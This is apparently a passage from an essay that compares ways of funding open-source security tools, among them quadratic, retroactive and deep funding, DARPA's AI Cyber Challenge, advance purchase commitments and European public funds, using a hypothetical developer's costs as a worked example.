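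In an S-process round, Ben needs only one recommender who cares about security to get funded. If that recommender values the first dollar at 10, draws a straight line down to zero at $300,000, and stops funding when the next dollar is worth 3, Ben gets $210,000 and has to let an engineer go. A curve that stays flat up to $300,000 and then drops would suit upkeep better. Either way, Ben has to apply again next year, perhaps to a panel that doesn't know him.

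Suppose Ben enters a quadratic funding round with a $100,000 matching pool, and 200 of his users give $20 each. The only other project has 2,000 users, and 400 of them give $20 each. The formula sets Ben's match at $796,000 and the other project's at $3,192,000. Scaled down to fit the pool, these become about $20,000 and $80,000, so Ben gets a quarter as much although he has 25 times as many users. Including donations, he has $24,000, which is less than a month's upkeep. The formula counts donors, and most people who rely on a security tool never think of donating to it.

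A retroactive fund can count users directly. If it has $1 million a year for tools with 200,000 active users in total, it pays $5 per user, and Ben gets $250,000 for his 50,000 users. With monthly payments, he would avoid most of the waiting that made this design so bad for Ana.

Neither quadratic nor retroactive funding pays for the first version, because Ben has few donors and no users before the tool exists. A lender could cover the $400,000, but later payments of $250,000 a year wouldn't cover the upkeep, so Ben could never repay the loan. An investor who wanted a 15% annual return over two years and gave the tool a 20% chance of catching on would need a reward of about $2.6 million on top of the upkeep.

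| Design | First version ($400,000) | Yearly upkeep ($300,000) | What decides the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program officer | All of it or nothing | All of it, until the officer moves on | The officer's investigation |
| S-process | Much of it, with one enthusiast | $210,000 to $300,000 | The shape of a recommender's curve |
| Quadratic funding | Almost nothing | About $24,000 | The number of donors |
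| Retroactive funding | Nothing | About $250,000 | The number of users |

Ben would do best with a grant for the first version of the tool, then payments based on how much people use it. Paying for use makes sense only if use is a good measure of protection.

### What is protection worth?

The yearly value of Ben's tool to its users is roughly

*N* × (*a* − *b*) × *L*,

where *N* is the number of users, *a* the chance that an attack would succeed against a user without the tool, *b* the chance with it, and *L* the average loss. If *a* is 1%, *b* is 0.6% and *L* is $2,000, the tool prevents 200 attacks a year and is worth $400,000, which is more than it costs.

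Ben can observe *b* if his users report the 300 attacks that succeeded, but he can't observe the other 200, because they didn't happen. Comparing his users with people who don't have the tool is misleading, since people who install security software are probably careful in other ways. If his users' risk without the tool would have been 0.7%, it prevents only 50 attacks and is worth $100,000, a third of its upkeep.

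An experiment could settle this for common attacks. Ben could give a new feature to a random half of his users and the rest a year later. With 25,000 people in each group, he would expect about 250 successful attacks in the group without the feature and 150 in the group with it, a difference five times as large as chance usually produces. With 1,000 in each group, he would expect ten and six, and chance could easily explain the gap. No such experiment is possible for an attack that might happen once in 20 years and shut down a power grid.

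Most funders would therefore count something easier, such as flaws found. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed attacks on only 14, about the same rate as for flaws in general. A fund that paid $1,000 per flaw would spend about $76,000 for each one with a confirmed attack. That figure overstates the waste, because a prompt fix can prevent an attack and some attacks go unnoticed, but the number of flaws found is still a poor measure of harm.

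Paying for reports also attracts bad ones. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their reward program in 2026 because the money drew careless and sometimes fake reports, many of them generated with AI. Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source program on October 1, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, received a little over 400 reports in a year, and only 43 led to a published vulnerability. An expert still had to answer the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*.

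Patches are a better unit, but automatic tests don't check them reliably. Researchers reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Some wrong patches hide the crash that revealed a flaw but leave the flaw in place.

Counting users has the opposite fault, because it misses people whom the tool protects. Suppose Ben's tool finds a flaw in a shared library with a million users, and the library's maintainers accept his patch. Everyone who updates the library is safer, but at least 950,000 of its users have never installed Ben's tool, so a fund that pays per user of the tool gives him nothing for protecting any of them.

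But a patch protects nobody until it is installed. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites a study in which organisations took 358 days to fix half of the known flaws in their third-party software. If they fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, about 86% are still there after 80 days. By then, according to VulnCheck, attackers have already exploited half of the flaws they will ever exploit.

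Some measures are also easy to fake. One machine can download a program thousands of times, and honest companies also inflate download counts when their systems rebuild software automatically. Fake user accounts create the same problem as Sybil attacks in quadratic funding, and Optimism's experience suggests that even honest teams will adapt their work to whatever the fund measures.

The best simple measure may be the number of patches that independent maintainers accept. Maintainers have to deal with the problems a bad patch causes, so they have a reason to refuse it. Ben could invent projects that accept every patch, but a fund could prevent this by listing the eligible projects in advance. It would still need to weight the projects, since a fix to OpenSSL matters more than a fix to a hobbyist's calendar app.

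### The AI Cyber Challenge

The real case closest to Ben's tool is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built programs that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, puts the total prize money at $30.5 million.

DARPA paid much of the prize money before the systems were finished. After a semifinal in August 2024, the best seven of 42 entrants received $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). In the final a year later, the top three received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA spent $14 million on promising early versions and $8.5 million on the best finished ones, so a small team could afford to compete for two years.

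*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the final. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models, and its system ran unattended for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs. Proving that a flaw existed earned up to 2 points and patching it earned up to 6, with half the points for the latest submissions. Systems that made many wrong submissions lost part of their score. The security company Theori lost 16.3 points this way and would otherwise have finished second. A maintainer would probably approve of these rules, since they reward fixes more than reports and penalise submissions that waste time.

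Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, Zhang and colleagues counted 25, and Woeste reports 27 that engineers reproduced. Some of the 27 were already fixed, and some were not security problems by the affected projects' definitions. Because informed counts of the same work can differ this much, a fund that pays per flaw should expect disputes over which flaws count.

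The winner, Team Atlanta, scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. Three of the seven systems had severe failures during the final, and one crashed early and never recovered. The standard method of feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes could have found 34 of the 63 flaws alone. A system that applied ordinary methods reliably would have finished in the top three. This suggests a funder can get a lot from steady engineering, the kind of work Ben's upkeep pays for.

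All seven teams had to release their systems as free software, but many of the systems were hard to use because they depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure. Team Atlanta's researchers built a framework called OSS-CRS to run them elsewhere. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took on the framework in April 2026.

DARPA also offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Some finalists have kept looking for flaws. One team's FuzzingBrain found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36 when Woeste wrote. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and nine of the flaws were fixed.

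These systems are therefore in use in 2026, but mostly by the people who built them. DARPA had particularly wanted to reach the operators of critical infrastructure. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, and one of its researchers told Cybersecurity Dive that some firms didn't understand the technology and others couldn't get permission to use it. Trail of Bits has done better with medical devices, working with the US health department. The challenge was a good way to pay for first versions, but it did much less to get them adopted, and only a small share of the prize money was for adoption.

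### Promising to buy in advance

A funder can also make an advance purchase commitment, which is a promise to pay a set price for any product that meets a set standard, made before anyone has built it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of child deaths in poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 for each of the early doses and agreed in return to supply later ones for no more than $3.50.

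In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the program had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But two of the vaccines were already at a late stage of development when the commitment began, so its success is better evidence that such promises can expand supply than that they can lead to inventions.

For Ben, the main attraction would be certainty. Optimism could stop its rewards at any time, and it did, but he could borrow against a signed contract for five years of payments. At 50,000 users, $6 per user each year would cover only his upkeep. Paying an early investor $2.6 million as well would raise the price to nearly $17.

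Software fits the model less well than vaccines do. Paying by the dose makes sense because each dose costs money to make, but another 50,000 users would cost Ben very little and double the funder's bill. The funder could lower the price as use grows, as the vaccine contract did. The standard would be harder to write. Attackers and AI models improve, so a test of flaw-finding software can be out of date within months, while a vaccine that worked in 2009 still works. An independent laboratory could update the test each year, but Ben would have to trust the laboratory.

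### Staff who fund infrastructure

In Europe, public money already pays for free software that few people would think to donate to, and staff choose the recipients. The Dutch foundation NLnet leads a coalition that distributes grants from the European Commission. NLnet (2026) announced 47 grants in October from a call that had closed in April. The grants went to projects including an encrypted group chat, a defence against programs that copy websites without permission, and an open design for a wind turbine. First grants usually range from €5,000 to €50,000, and NLnet pays as teams complete agreed milestones. A grant of that size would buy Ben a new feature, but at most about two months of upkeep.

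Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency comes closer to what he needs. The German government set up its forerunner, the Sovereign Tech Fund, in 2022 to support basic components that other software depends on. By late 2024 it had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects, or roughly €350,000 each, about a year of Ben's upkeep. Its staff consider how widely others rely on a component and how badly it needs help. This avoids the main fault of quadratic funding, because a component can score well without any donors.

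Both funds use much the same method as a program officer. They suit Ben better because maintenance is part of their purpose, so he doesn't have to present the eighth year of work on his tool as a breakthrough. However, their staff can examine only a limited number of the thousands of components in modern software.

### Deep funding

Deep funding, which Buterin and others proposed in late 2024, is meant to solve that problem. It divides the credit for a useful program among the components the program relies on. AI models estimate the shares for the whole network, and human jurors check a sample. The models that best match the jurors set the payments.

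Suppose a sponsor has $150,000 for two programs, and the winning model assigns two-thirds of the credit to the first. That program receives $100,000. If the model attributes 40% of the program's value to original work, the program keeps $40,000 and the other $60,000 goes to its components. A component with a quarter of the components' total weight gets $15,000, even if few of the program's users have heard of it.

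Ben might still do badly, because his tool checks programs but doesn't run inside them. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, a report by a developer who rebuilt the jurors' software, lists testing and build tools among the clutter that made jurors' early comparisons absurd. A model that learned from such jurors would probably give a tool like Ben's little credit, however many flaws it had prevented.

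Buterin put up $250,000 for the first trial, including $170,000 for open-source projects, according to Gitcoin's *DeepFunding*. The network had more than 40,000 links between Ethereum projects. A contest for model builders, with $30,000 in prizes, closed at the end of June 2025 (*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*).

The jury was the weak point. Over about nine months, 45 jurors made some 650 comparisons, each time judging which of two projects was more valuable and by how much. They disagreed about the winner 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They also exaggerated the differences. The typical juror called the better project five times as valuable, but a ratio of 1.8 best fitted all the comparisons. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as another project, and after the organisers combined all the data, Solidity was due about a quarter of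 the money.

A second round, with 98 projects, began collecting judgments in December 2025. The new software gave jurors AI-written summaries, which they liked, and suggested an answer for each comparison. Buterin promoted the public launch, but it still produced only about 20 jurors who finished. The best data came from an organiser's one-on-one sessions with maintainers. *Lessons from Building Verdict* concludes that motivation was a bigger obstacle than the software, and recommends requiring projects to take part in judging before they can receive money. That would bring in jurors who know the code but also have a stake in the result.

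Another problem is that when maintainers judged components, the software filled in AI-generated weights and asked them to make corrections. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, assumed that most jurors would change only a few values, so he used those weights as the main guide for his own entry. That was a sensible way to win, but a contest in which models predict another model's suggestions is a poor test of both the models and the suggestions. Jurors could answer a random share of the questions without seeing suggestions, which would show how much the suggestions sway them.

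The organisers have also planned to replace the modelling contest with a prediction market, in which traders bet on what the jurors will decide (*Deep Funding*). Traders who expect few careful jurors have little reason to study the projects carefully. Both versions reward agreement with the jury, so neither can show whether the money kept important software alive.

### What Buterin thinks defensive tools need

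Buterin is interested in these methods partly because he wants to speed up defensive technology, which he calls "d/acc". In a January 2025 essay, *d/acc: one year later*, he argued that d/acc needs strong, decentralised funding of public goods. Tools that leave no one in control are hard to make money from, since a company usually makes money by controlling something. For example, Ben can't easily charge for a program that anyone may copy and run.

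Buterin accepted two common criticisms of public goods funding, that it can become an excuse for central planning and that it can reward whatever sounds good and whoever plays the social game best. He offered deep funding as a response to the second criticism. It uses narrow questions about credit and checks the answers, which gives charm less influence than it would have in a vote on who has done the most for humanity.

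The later trials support only part of his case. Narrow questions were easier to combine into payments, but organisers still had to recruit most jurors through personal contacts. Buterin still called for a prediction-market version after a related contest in which 11 models forecast a $1.5 million grant round, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. He has also used a simpler method for early work. Balvi, the fund he created for work against Covid and future pandemics, picks its projects directly, much as a regrantor would. That is consistent with Ben's experience, since he needed somebody's judgment before there was any credit to divide.

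### When somebody else would pay

Customers may also buy a tool that is visible and useful. Suppose 100 of Ben's users are companies that would each pay $4,000 a year for technical support. He would collect $400,000 a year, and a $300,000 grant would add little to the tool. The grant might even do harm if it let him put off finding customers until the money ran out.

Suppose instead that he could cover his costs only by charging everyone, and that 45,000 users would leave. The grant then keeps those users protected. At the first estimate above, $8 a year for each user, it produces $360,000 of benefit for $300,000. At the lower estimate of $2 each, it produces only $90,000, and the donor should spend the money elsewhere. A donor therefore has to ask how many people a price would exclude, as well as whether the tool could survive as a business.

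AI Cyber Challenge finalists have differed on whether to sell their systems. Theori sells its system to businesses. Trail of Bits has kept its own mainly for open-source work, and its research director told Cybersecurity Dive that selling the tool would fundamentally change the company.

AI companies and their partners now pay for a good deal of this work. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that in the first week of a project with OpenAI, engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 open-source projects. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) covers several more industry efforts. These companies have good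 reasons to protect software they use and to be seen doing so. A donor who paid for another scan of Linux or OpenSSL would mostly be saving them money.

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which typically gives $30,000 to $100,000, accepts applications from businesses but expects them to explain why they need a grant. That question is harder to answer for a tool with no company behind it yet. A donor could offer Ben a loan that he repays if he finds customers, or pay for the first version on condition that it stays free.

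The market is weakest where users are slow, poor or unaware of the danger. Hospitals and utilities that run old equipment have the most to lose, but Theori has found them among the hardest customers to win. Small projects with one tired maintainer attract few corporate volunteers. These projects may benefit less from another tool that finds flaws than from a person who checks the patches, helps the maintainer release them and persuades people to install them. That work is easy to observe, but a fund that pays only for software won't cover it.
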